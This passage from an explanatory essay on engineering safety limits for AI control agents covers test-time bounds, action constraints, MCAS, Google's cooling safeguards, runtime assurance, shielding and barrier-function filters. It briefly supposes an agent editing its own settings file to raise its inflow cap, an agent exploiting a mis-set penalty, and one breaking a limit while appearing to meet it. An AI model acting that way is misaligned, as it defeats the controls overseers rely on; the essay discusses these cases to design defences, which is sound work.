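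The overflow now happens about every 21 months instead of every 19 years, and the rate lies outside every SIL band. A layer ten times more reliable barely helps, lowering the rate only to about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. A second gauge would lower it far more. This is why IEC asks engineers to assess shared causes of failure between the control system and the protective layers, and gives the example of material that plugs both the relief valves and the sensors.

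Engineers can at least inspect the physical separation between hardware components, such as a second gauge, power supply or cabinet. Software errors come from human reasoning, and different people can make similar mistakes in reasoning. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven of every 10,000 inputs. Versions failed on the same input much more often than independent programs would have, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

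Butler and Finelli calculate how much that assumption matters. They take three versions of a program that vote once a second, each of which errs once in a million runs. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least two are wrong together in a given hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without assuming independence, they can conclude only that the chance is between zero and about 10⁻², even though each version's error rate is the same.

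The same doubt applies when one AI model checks another, especially if they learned from similar data, so multiplying their error rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often both will be wrong. CISA and its partners go further, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

### Why testing cannot close the gap

If nobody can assume a low failure rate, the obvious alternative is to measure it. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A car with a failure rate F per mile has a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−nF), of driving n miles without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, the testers need a failure-free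 run so long that a car with rate F would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−nF) = 0.05, so nF = ln 20 ≈ 3

Under the rule of three, the number of miles a car must drive without a death to rule out a given death rate is three divided by that rate. For the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the car does have fatal crashes, measuring its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so ruling out the human injury rate takes only about 4 million miles without an injury.

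By the same rule, showing that the tank agent makes fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors per hour takes three million error-free hours, or 342 years on one tank. A hundred identical tanks would need three and a half years, and a simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would need about four months. Such testing is expensive but possible. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns what they call ultrareliability, or rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the SIL 2 band lies just above that.

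Below 10⁻⁷, the required test times become impractically long. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, a common aviation-style requirement, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. For a system that, like the tank agent, gets one input a minute, they calculate about 1,900 years, even if each test took a tenth of a second.

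Testing still takes too long when programmers fix bugs as they find them. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed the first six bugs. Extending this trend, they estimate that a system with one input a minute would reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour after about 17 bugs were removed. Finding the last one alone would take 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. This estimate is optimistic for a learned agent, because retraining it to fix one error may introduce others.

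According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

For AI agents, the larger obstacle may be that the agent under test keeps changing. Strictly, a failure-free run is evidence only about the version tested. If the company with 100 tanks updates its agent every month, each version collects about 73,000 hours. By the rule of three, that many hours without a failure would exclude only failure rates above 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 40 times the upper end of the SIL 2 band. The fast simulator avoids this problem, but it shows how the agent behaves in the simulator, and the research factory's heating controller did worse on the real network.

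Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the successor to that project, has now nearly reached their figure, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, according to its *Safety Impact* page. These miles still fall short of the proof the formula calls for, because they span years of changing software and the page counts deaths together with serious injuries. Most importantly, Kalra and Paddock's argument was about proof *before* release, and Waymo collected these miles by running a taxi service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that releasing the cars without waiting for proof could help them match human drivers sooner and save more lives overall, but also that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

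### Where physical systems are easier

Invoice agents can also take irreversible actions. A company may never recover money sent to a fraudster, and it cannot make customer data private again once an agent has published it. Software also does its damage faster. In the six seconds it takes the tank's level to rise by one centimetre at an inflow of 0.3, a payment program could send hundreds of transfers.

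Engineers do, however, know in advance the equation that governs the tank's level. If the inlet pipe cannot deliver more than 0.3, even the worst possible agent needs at least ten minutes to raise the level from 9.0 m to the limit, as long as the drain works. There is no similar formula for calculating the worst possible consequence of an email. Du and Chan point to decades of control research that provides mathematical guarantees of stability for physical systems.

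The equation can also reveal a faulty gauge. With an inflow of 0.3, the level should rise by 0.1 m every minute, so if the reading stays at 9.2 m for two minutes, something is wrong. Either the gauge has stuck or the drain may have started taking 0.3, but reducing the inflow is safe in both cases.

Physical protection can also work without any software. An overflow pipe just below a tank's fill limit, if it is wide enough, prevents overfilling even when the agent makes a mistake, a gauge breaks or a computer fails. IEC advises designing processes to be inherently safe where reasonably practicable, and HSE prefers simple protective measures to complex ones. Payment systems have rough equivalents, such as a daily transfer limit that the bank enforces, but it is much harder to think of one for an agent that can write to anyone on the internet.

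An agent controlling a fenced-off tank with a small inlet and a good overflow pipe may well be easier to make safe than an invoice agent with an open email account. A reactor is harder than the tank because its reactions can speed up and its contents may be toxic. A driverless taxi also faces deadlines and can cause irreversible harm, but it lacks most of the tank's advantages, since no equation predicts what a pedestrian will do next and a street can't be fitted with a safeguard like an overflow pipe.

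## How are the limits on an agent's actions set?

Engineers limit where and when an agent may operate (its ODD) and which commands it may issue there (its action space). Each limit depends on the other. With the tank at 9.0 m, an inflow cap of 0.3 m per minute guarantees ten minutes before the water reaches the tank's limit, but only three minutes and 20 seconds if the drain is blocked.

### Where and when the agent may operate

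SAE's standard J3016 defines the ODD too generally for an engineer to know what to write down. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, provides a checklist. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), environment (weather, light and radio connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). It divides each category into finer ones and requires measurable boundaries. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, for example, its ODD should give a figure, such as less than 2.5 mm per hour.

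Leaving out a limit can be dangerous under these rules, because anything a developer names includes everything beneath it in the hierarchy. An ODD that lists rainfall without a figure also covers cloudbursts, and one that lists a mapped zone covers every road inside it unless the developer explicitly excludes some. ISO also concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may encounter.

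The ODD can also change the action space. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

While driving, the vehicle has to compare current conditions with its ODD and predict an exit early enough to respond. Suppose the limit is 2.5 mm of rain per hour, the rain is getting heavier by 0.1 mm per hour every minute, and the car needs four minutes to reach a safe place to stop. The car has to head for that place by the time the rain reaches 2.1 mm per hour. Depending on its design, a vehicle about to leave its ODD can ask a person to take over, continue in a reduced mode, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop.

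According to its abstract, the ISO standard sets no requirements for monitoring these conditions. This is a serious gap, because an ODD protects nobody if the vehicle can't tell when it has left it. Rainfall is easy to measure, but a vehicle may not notice that a police officer's gestures have replaced the traffic lights. Under guidance from the University of York, developers must also demonstrate that the vehicle can detect when it has left its ODD and reach a safe state. If they can't show that the vehicle is safe within its ODD, they may have to narrow the ODD further. They can also widen it as evidence accumulates, as Waymo has done by adding cities.

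### What the agent may command

Engineers can limit an agent's commands in several ways, which they usually combine. The last column of the table below comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. Their agent ran the plants that chill water for air conditioning at a university and a mixed-use commercial building.

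| Type of limit | On the tank | On the cooling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables it can write | Only the inflow setpoint | Twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps |
| Range | Inflow from 0 to 0.5 m per minute | Chiller temperature from 40 to 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) |
| Rate of change | Up by at most 0.1 each minute | A largest permitted change per five-minute step |
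| Discrete steps | Multiples of 0.05 | Multiples of a fixed step for each setting |
| Preconditions | No inflow above 0.2 once the level reaches 9.6 m | The plant ignores commands that don't apply to its current operating mode |
| Totals or frequency | At most 2.5 m of inflow in any ten minutes | A chiller may not turn on and off more than once in two hours |
| Approval | An operator must confirm before the emergency drain opens | None for single commands, but an operator has to switch AI control on |

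Discrete steps make an agent easier to test. The heating controller in the research factory had only 81 possible commands, so engineers could examine each one. With twelve settings, Luo and colleagues counted about 10 million combinations, even with only four values for each continuous setting. The other limits reduced that number to around 100,000.

The limits usually come from past operating data. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that Google researchers used to control the fans and water valves on a data centre's server floor. They restricted each control to a range that historical data suggested was safe, and limited how much it could change between 30-second steps because large changes can wear out equipment. Where no such data exist, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

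Writing the limits down is difficult. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on the agent's commands and 24 on their results. The building managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to list every possible one in advance. Some limits conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted command. Others used different units from the sensors they referred to, which can make even a strict limit ineffective.

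### Hard constraints and penalties

A hard constraint removes forbidden commands before the agent chooses. A soft constraint leaves them available but subtracts a penalty from the agent's score for using them, so the agent can still give up some safety to do better on its goal.

Suppose every 10 cm of water that the tank agent stores overnight, when electricity is cheap, saves €4. Engineers want the level to stay below 9.8 m, so they charge the agent €5 for each 10 cm above that. On most nights the agent stops at 9.8 m. But if electricity prices change and the saving rises to €6, each further 10 cm earns the agent a net €1, so it keeps filling. The agent is working correctly, but the engineers set the penalty for a different electricity price.

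A very large penalty doesn't fully solve this, because the agent weighs it by its own estimate of the chance that it will be incurred. If the penalty for an overflow is €10,000 and the agent estimates the chance of one at 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is only €1. An agent that underestimates the chance of an overflow will also underestimate the expected penalty.

According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), one system that corrected the agent's commands after the agent chose them broke temperature limits far less often than systems that relied on penalties. The correction may not explain the whole difference, because that system had also first learned to imitate existing control.

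Hard constraints have a weakness of their own. Engineers can guarantee that the agent never commands more than 0.3 m per minute, but they can't guarantee in the same way that the level stays below 10 m, because the level also depends on the drain. Luo and colleagues therefore treated the two kinds of limit differently. Their software never proposed a command outside the permitted ranges. For results such as water temperature, ten neural networks predicted what each command would do, and the software discarded a command unless

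average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

On the tank, a command with a predicted peak of 9.8 m and a spread of 0.1 m would pass. With a spread of 0.3 m it would be rejected, because the networks' predictions differ too much. This rule makes the agent more cautious where its predictions are less certain, but it doesn't work if all ten networks are wrong in the same way. In the live tests, the agent broke some of the limits on results, though about as rarely as the conventional controller did.

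Lazic and colleagues also set strict limits on the fans and valves, but for temperature they used a penalty that grew with the square of the deviation from the target. The penalty for missing by 0.5 degrees was therefore 25 times as large as for missing by 0.1 degrees. Such a penalty suits a server floor, where a slightly warm aisle does little harm, but it would be a poor way to keep a tank from overflowing.

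A limit on a result also depends on the sensor that measures that result. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the supply pipe, so the agent set the chiller to 47 °F and the supply sensor showed 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, which it is if the supply sensor is right. But if that sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is at 47 °F and the agent is breaking the limit while appearing to meet it.

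### Why a limit on each step is not enough

Limits on the rate of change are easy to enforce, but they don't control where a series of small changes leads. Suppose the tank stands at 9.0 m with an inflow of 0.2, which matches the drain, and the agent may raise the inflow by at most 0.1 each minute:

| Minute | Inflow (m per minute) | Rise during the minute (m) | Level at the end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
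| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

Every step obeys the rule, and the tank reaches its limit in four minutes.

If the same limit applies to reductions, then after the fourth minute the agent can cut the inflow only to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.3. This adds another 0.6 m of water before the level stops rising. The limit should slow only the opening of the valve, so that the agent can close it at once.

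Limiting the total an agent may add over a period helps, but it may only delay the problem. If the agent may add at most 2.5 m of water in any ten minutes, and the drain removes 2.0 m in that time, the level can rise by only 0.5 m in those ten minutes. But an agent that holds the inflow at 0.25 m per minute stays within the limit and still fills the tank in 20 minutes.

A limit that depends on the level works. Suppose the agent may never set the inflow above 0.5, and must cut it to 0.2 or less once the gauge reads 9.6 m. In the worst case, the gauge reads just under 9.6 m when the agent chooses 0.5, and a minute later the level is just under 9.9 m. This limit is a very simple safety filter, a program that corrects unsafe commands, and it works only if the drain and the gauge are working.

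Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), on the 737 MAX airliner, combined these weaknesses, with fatal results. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, and followed a fixed rule written by engineers. When the aircraft's nose appeared to point too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In Boeing's original design, MCAS activated only when the aircraft was experiencing high g-forces, and each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, which meant that a single sensor measuring the angle of the airflow could trigger the system. The stabiliser could travel a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down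 direction, so two activations at the new limit could move it all the way, compared with about eight at the old limit.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and its limit on stabiliser movement applied to each activation rather than to the total. When the pilots used their switches to move the stabiliser back, the system reset, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again if the sensor reading was still high.

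On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots countered it repeatedly before losing control. All 189 people on board died. Another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

Boeing's redesign fixed each weakness with a simple limit. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

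### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centre cooling system combines many of these limits. It began in 2016 as an advisory system. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. Some predicted the site's energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits.

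In a test at a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by 40% and overhead energy, meaning everything except computing, by 15%. The effect on total electricity use is much smaller because Google's data centres have little overhead. In 2025 they averaged 9 units of overhead energy for every 100 units used for computing, according to Google. At a site with that average, a 15% cut in overhead would save about 1.2% of the site's electricity.

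Google's operators, like Swissgrid's later, found that carrying out recommendations took too much effort, so Google let its system act directly. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain that every five minutes the system, which runs in the cloud, reads the data centre's sensors, predicts the effects of possible commands and sends back the best permitted ones. They also list eight safeguards.

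Two of these restrict the commands themselves. The system estimates its uncertainty about each possible command and discards those it has little confidence in. The remaining commands then go through two layers of verification. The cloud system checks them against limits the operators defined, and the data centre's local control system checks them again against its own limits.

The other six help Google detect problems and take back control. The system continuously checks whether it is violating a safety constraint, and the cloud and the data centre are in constant communication. After a violation, control automatically fails over to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Conventional rules are ready to run the plant whenever the AI stops, and a human operator can override it at any time.

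Google also accepted lower savings by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They compare the AI with historical performance, so other changes at the sites may explain part of the gain. They also don't report how often each safeguard intervened, which would be better evidence of safety than the savings are.

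Later trials have compared learned cooling controllers with conventional ones more carefully. Luo and colleagues built on Google's algorithm and alternated daily between their agent and Trane's conventional controller for three months at each of two sites. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, they found savings of 9% and 13%. These savings are smaller than Google's but more convincing, especially since Trane had tuned its controller beforehand. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment.

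The same survey doesn't count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might have been a different kind of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's. Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning makes little difference to how its actions are limited, since both systems predict the results of possible commands and reject those that would break a constraint.

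In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a learned controller saved 14–21% of cooling energy during 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, without violating any safety or operational constraint. By the rule of three, this result rules out only violation rates above about one every 28 days. That is encouraging for a cooling plant with a backup controller, but far too little evidence for a system that people's lives depend on.

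The size of the savings elsewhere is uncertain. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

A limit offers little protection if the agent can change it. If engineers store the tank's inflow cap in a settings file on the agent's server, an agent with permission to edit the file could raise the cap to reach its target sooner, and a software fault could overwrite it. A cap inside the local flow controller is safer if the agent can send setpoints but can't change the controller's settings. A narrow section of inlet pipe that passes at most 0.3 m per minute is safer still, because no command can widen it. A limit that exists only in a language model's instructions is the weakest, so engineers use validators, which are separate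 programs that can reject the model's commands.

The same reasoning applies to interlocks. If a high-level switch closes the tank's inlet, the agent may need to read the switch's status but shouldn't be able to reset or disable the switch. The switch should also have its own sensor and its own wiring to the valve, so that it still works if the agent's computer has a fault.

Luo and colleagues' cooling agent had this kind of separation. The building's control system checked each command and could change it before passing it on. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce a command. The agent could then resume control only after someone at Trane flipped a switch.

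Network design can further separate the AI system from the plant's equipment. CISA and its partner agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system, with no permanent connection back in. They recommend one-way transfer for data that has to reach business networks, and some plants enforce this with hardware that physically cannot carry signals the other way. An attacker who takes over the AI system then has no direct route to the equipment.

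One-way transfer suits an agent that only advises, since a person can enter its recommendations by hand. An agent that controls equipment needs a channel for sending commands in, as Google's cloud system did. Engineers can restrict that channel to a few named setpoints and have the local controller check every value. The agencies also advise companies to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and to define in advance when control returns to a system without AI.

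### What tight limits cost

Tight limits reduce performance, a tradeoff Google accepted when it narrowed its system's range. When Luo and colleagues compared their agent's decisions with the conventional controller's, they found several cases where the conventional controller had made a useful move that the agent's limits ruled out. They worked with Trane to relax those limits.

The more serious drawback is that a tightly limited agent may be unable to respond to events nobody planned for. Suppose firefighters draw on the tank and raise the outflow from 0.2 to 0.6 m per minute. If the agent can't set the inflow above 0.3, the level falls by 0.3 m per minute and the tank is empty after half an hour. An agent that could set the inflow to 0.6 would keep it full. The cap protects against overflow, but in this case it would make the fire harder to fight, so operators need a way to lift it without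 relying on the agent.

Tight limits also keep engineers from collecting the data they need to loosen them safely. Luo and colleagues' conventional controller had repeated many of the same settings for months, and models trained on its records often made predictions that didn't depend on the agent's commands. Lazic and colleagues found a similar problem on the server floor, where cooling cost about 7% more, in comparable conditions, with a model trained on a week of ordinary operation than with one trained on three hours of deliberate experiments within safe ranges.

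Luo and colleagues also let their agent experiment in about 5% of its decisions, or some 14 a day, by trying a promising command whose effects were less certain. The software first removed commands outside the permitted ranges and those it predicted would break a limit, so the agent could learn about unfamiliar settings without going beyond what the engineers had approved.

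## How can a simpler checker keep a complex agent within safe limits?

An inflow limit that tightens as the tank fills works with any agent, because engineers can enforce it without understanding the agent. Runtime assurance extends this idea to more complicated systems. It uses a small program, which engineers can verify, to check the commands of a large program that they can't verify. The small program overrides the large one before the system leaves a safe region.

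### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture, an early and influential form of runtime assurance, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

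*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but can't prove it for a faster one. They can still use the fast program if a verified layer lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. The check takes a single pass through the list. If the result is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

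Physical control is harder because there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. Filling a water tank tonight may be a good or bad decision depending on tomorrow's demand. Sha's solution is for the switch to check only whether the backup controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If it could, the switch lets the complex controller's command through.

The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

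For this to work, faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switch. The backup must also run in time and keep working under every fault the engineers have assumed.

### Why a safe state may already be hopeless

The *safe set* contains every state that breaks no limit, which for the tank means every level up to 10 m. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some available sequence of commands can keep the system in the safe set from then on. (Many control papers use "safe set" for the recoverable set.) *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car is in the safe set until it goes over the edge, but it leaves the recoverable set long before that, when braking can no longer save it.

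Suppose the tank has a larger inlet that delivers 1.2 m per minute, and its valve takes a minute to close at a steady rate. After the valve starts closing, the level rises another 0.42 m before the drain overtakes the inflow. At 9.7 m the tank is safe but not recoverable, because the water will peak at 10.12 m even if the valve starts closing immediately. With this inflow, the tank is recoverable only up to 9.58 m. With an inflow of 0.3 m per minute, the same valve stops the rise within half a centimetre. Whether the tank can recover therefore depends on the inflow as well as the level.

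A switch that waits for the water to reach 10 m acts too late. If it checks only every 15 seconds, it has to act by 9.33 m, because the level rises by 0.25 m between checks and 9.58 m is already too late.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Some of the best operational evidence for this kind of override comes from fighter jets flown by people. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Hard manoeuvres can disorient pilots or knock them unconscious.

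The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict a collision. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified controller and the pull-up is the backup.

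The system intervenes late by design. One requirement Air Combat Command describes is that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had already begun to recover the aircraft when the student came round. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of Lockheed's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many aircraft and pilots when announcing in December 2026 that Israel would install it. The count may be out of date, because Lockheed's page also describes installations due in 2019 and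 2020 as future plans.

These saves are persuasive because an unconscious pilot diving towards the ground has little other chance of survival. But a list of saves doesn't include unnecessary pull-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, but this figure describes its capability, not its measured record in service.

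Auto GCAS's task is also easier than that of most agents' checkers, because the terrain hardly changes and one manoeuvre works in most emergencies. A driverless car can't use a stored map to predict where pedestrians will be in three seconds.

### Shielding

Shielding handles a wider range of rules, including those about sequences of actions. Engineers write the rules in formal logic and describe everything the environment might do in a simplified model with a finite number of states. An algorithm then treats control as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does within the model.

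Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this on a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. To reduce wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank.

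A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. It can be built without knowing how the agent works. If the shield's model of the environment is right, the agent obeys the rules even while it is still learning, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation.

If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a fault lets in 3 litres per second and the tank fills sooner than the model allows. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, once an observation contradicts the model, the shield permits every action from then on. This is mathematically consistent, because the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. On a real tank, it would be a dangerous default, and engineers should switch to a backup controller instead.

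Agents can also learn to rely on the shield. If an agent proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe replacement, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing such proposals, but the trained agent may still make some, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### A barrier function for the tank

Shields suit systems that engineers can divide into a manageable number of states, while control barrier functions suit quantities that vary continuously, such as level or speed. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Roughly, the theorem is that a system stays inside a region if it never moves outward at the boundary.

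Applied directly to the tank, this rule would let the agent fill at full speed until the water reached exactly 10 m. A barrier function slows the water down before it gets there. Let x be the level and h = 10 − x the remaining distance to the limit. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −0.5 × h

so the distance may never shrink faster than 50% of its current value per minute. The level changes by the inflow minus 0.2, which means h changes by 0.2 minus the inflow. Substituting this gives

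inflow ≤ 0.2 + 0.5 × (10 − x)

At 9.0 m, the inflow may not exceed 0.7. The filter cuts a command of 1.2 to 0.7, the closest permitted value, and leaves a command of 0.3 unchanged. If the agent keeps commanding 1.2, the level reaches 9.39 m after one minute, 9.63 m after two and 9.92 m after five, but never 10 m. With several actuators, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted combination closest to the agent's command.

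The filter has to update often enough. If it acts once a minute, the water still never reaches 10 m, but if it acts every three minutes, it holds the inflow at 0.7 for the first three minutes and the water rises to 10.5 m.

The filter also needs an accurate gauge. Suppose the gauge reads 0.6 m too low:

| True level (m) | Inflow limit with an accurate gauge | Inflow limit with the gauge reading 0.6 m low |
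|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 9.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 10.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10.6 | 0 (valve closed) | 0.20 |

If the agent keeps requesting 1.2, the water passes the real limit after about two minutes and approaches 10.6 m. The gauge reading approaches only 10.0 m, so the filter registers no violation. Comparing the rate of rise with the inflow exposes a stuck gauge but not one that is always 0.6 m low, because that gauge's reading still rises at the right speed. Catching this error requires an independent trip with its own sensor.

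### Reachability analysis and predictive filters

The barrier calculation assumed that the inflow changes immediately. If the valve takes a minute to close, it may not cut the inflow as fast as the filter requires.

Reachability analysis deals with this by computing the recoverable set itself. For every state, it calculates how close the system would come to failure if the controller did everything possible to avoid it. At 9.7 m with an inflow of 1.2, the slow valve can at best limit the peak to 10.12 m, a margin of −0.12 m. A negative margin means failure is unavoidable. The analysis needs a model of the system and of any disturbances the system should withstand. If these models are right, it finds the largest possible recoverable set, so a filter based on it interferes no more than necessary.

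The number of states becomes a problem as variables are added. With 100 values for each variable, the tank's level and inflow give 10,000 combinations. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified aircraft model with eight variables, which would give 10¹⁶ combinations, and a model of a small drone with 13, which would give 10²⁶.

A predictive safety filter avoids most of this work by examining only the current situation. Before passing on a command, it simulates that command followed by a backup manoeuvre. It accepts the command only if the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the engineers know how to keep safe.

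Suppose the tank's inflow is already 1.2 and the filter decides every 15 seconds whether to let it continue. At 9.2 m, another 15 seconds would bring the level to 9.45 m, and if the valve began closing then, the level would peak at 9.87 m, so the filter accepts. At 9.4 m, the same wait would lead to a peak of 10.07 m, so the filter starts closing the valve at once and the level peaks at 9.82 m. If the model is right, the filter can always keep the level within the limit, because it checked that the backup would work before accepting the previous command.

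This method needs a simulation that runs much faster than the real system. It also rules out any state that only a manoeuvre other than the backup could keep safe. For example, if the backup can only close the inlet, the filter rejects some commands that would be safe if the backup could also open an emergency drain.

### Testing a filter against a hostile pilot

Singletary and colleagues combined barrier functions with the predictive approach on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Their filter simulates a 180-degree level turn from the aircraft's current state and finds how close that turn would come to breaking any limit. As this margin h shrinks, the filter gradually takes over from the pilot:

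command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ = e^(−βh) as long as the margin is positive, and β sets how late the filter steps in. Far from any limit λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

In September 2024, the researchers ran 14 test scenarios over five flights, with pilots who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then descend below the lower one, but the aircraft crossed neither. In another test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards closed airspace, but the filter kept the aircraft flying parallel to the boundary.

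The g-force limits held less well. The filter never commanded more than the permitted 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded that by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complex than the model's. Singletary and colleagues still report complete success on all 14 scenarios. Even if all 14 count as successes, they can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in five. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology.

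Still, the pilot's deliberate attacks make this a more demanding test than normal flying. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and filter. Giving the filter more authority could have reduced the bobbing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control. The filter also began to intervene relatively far above the floor, which left the pilot with less usable airspace.

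The researchers say the same filter could supervise an AI pilot, but a human piloted these flights. The result should partly carry over, because a filter like this doesn't need information about who or what is giving the commands. However, an AI pilot might push against the limits in ways that no test pilot thought to try.

### Filters for language-model agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (October 2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues applied reachability analysis to agents that receive the state of the world as text. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to estimate the margin that reachability analysis would compute, and to choose recovery actions when that margin ran out. They tested it only in simulation.

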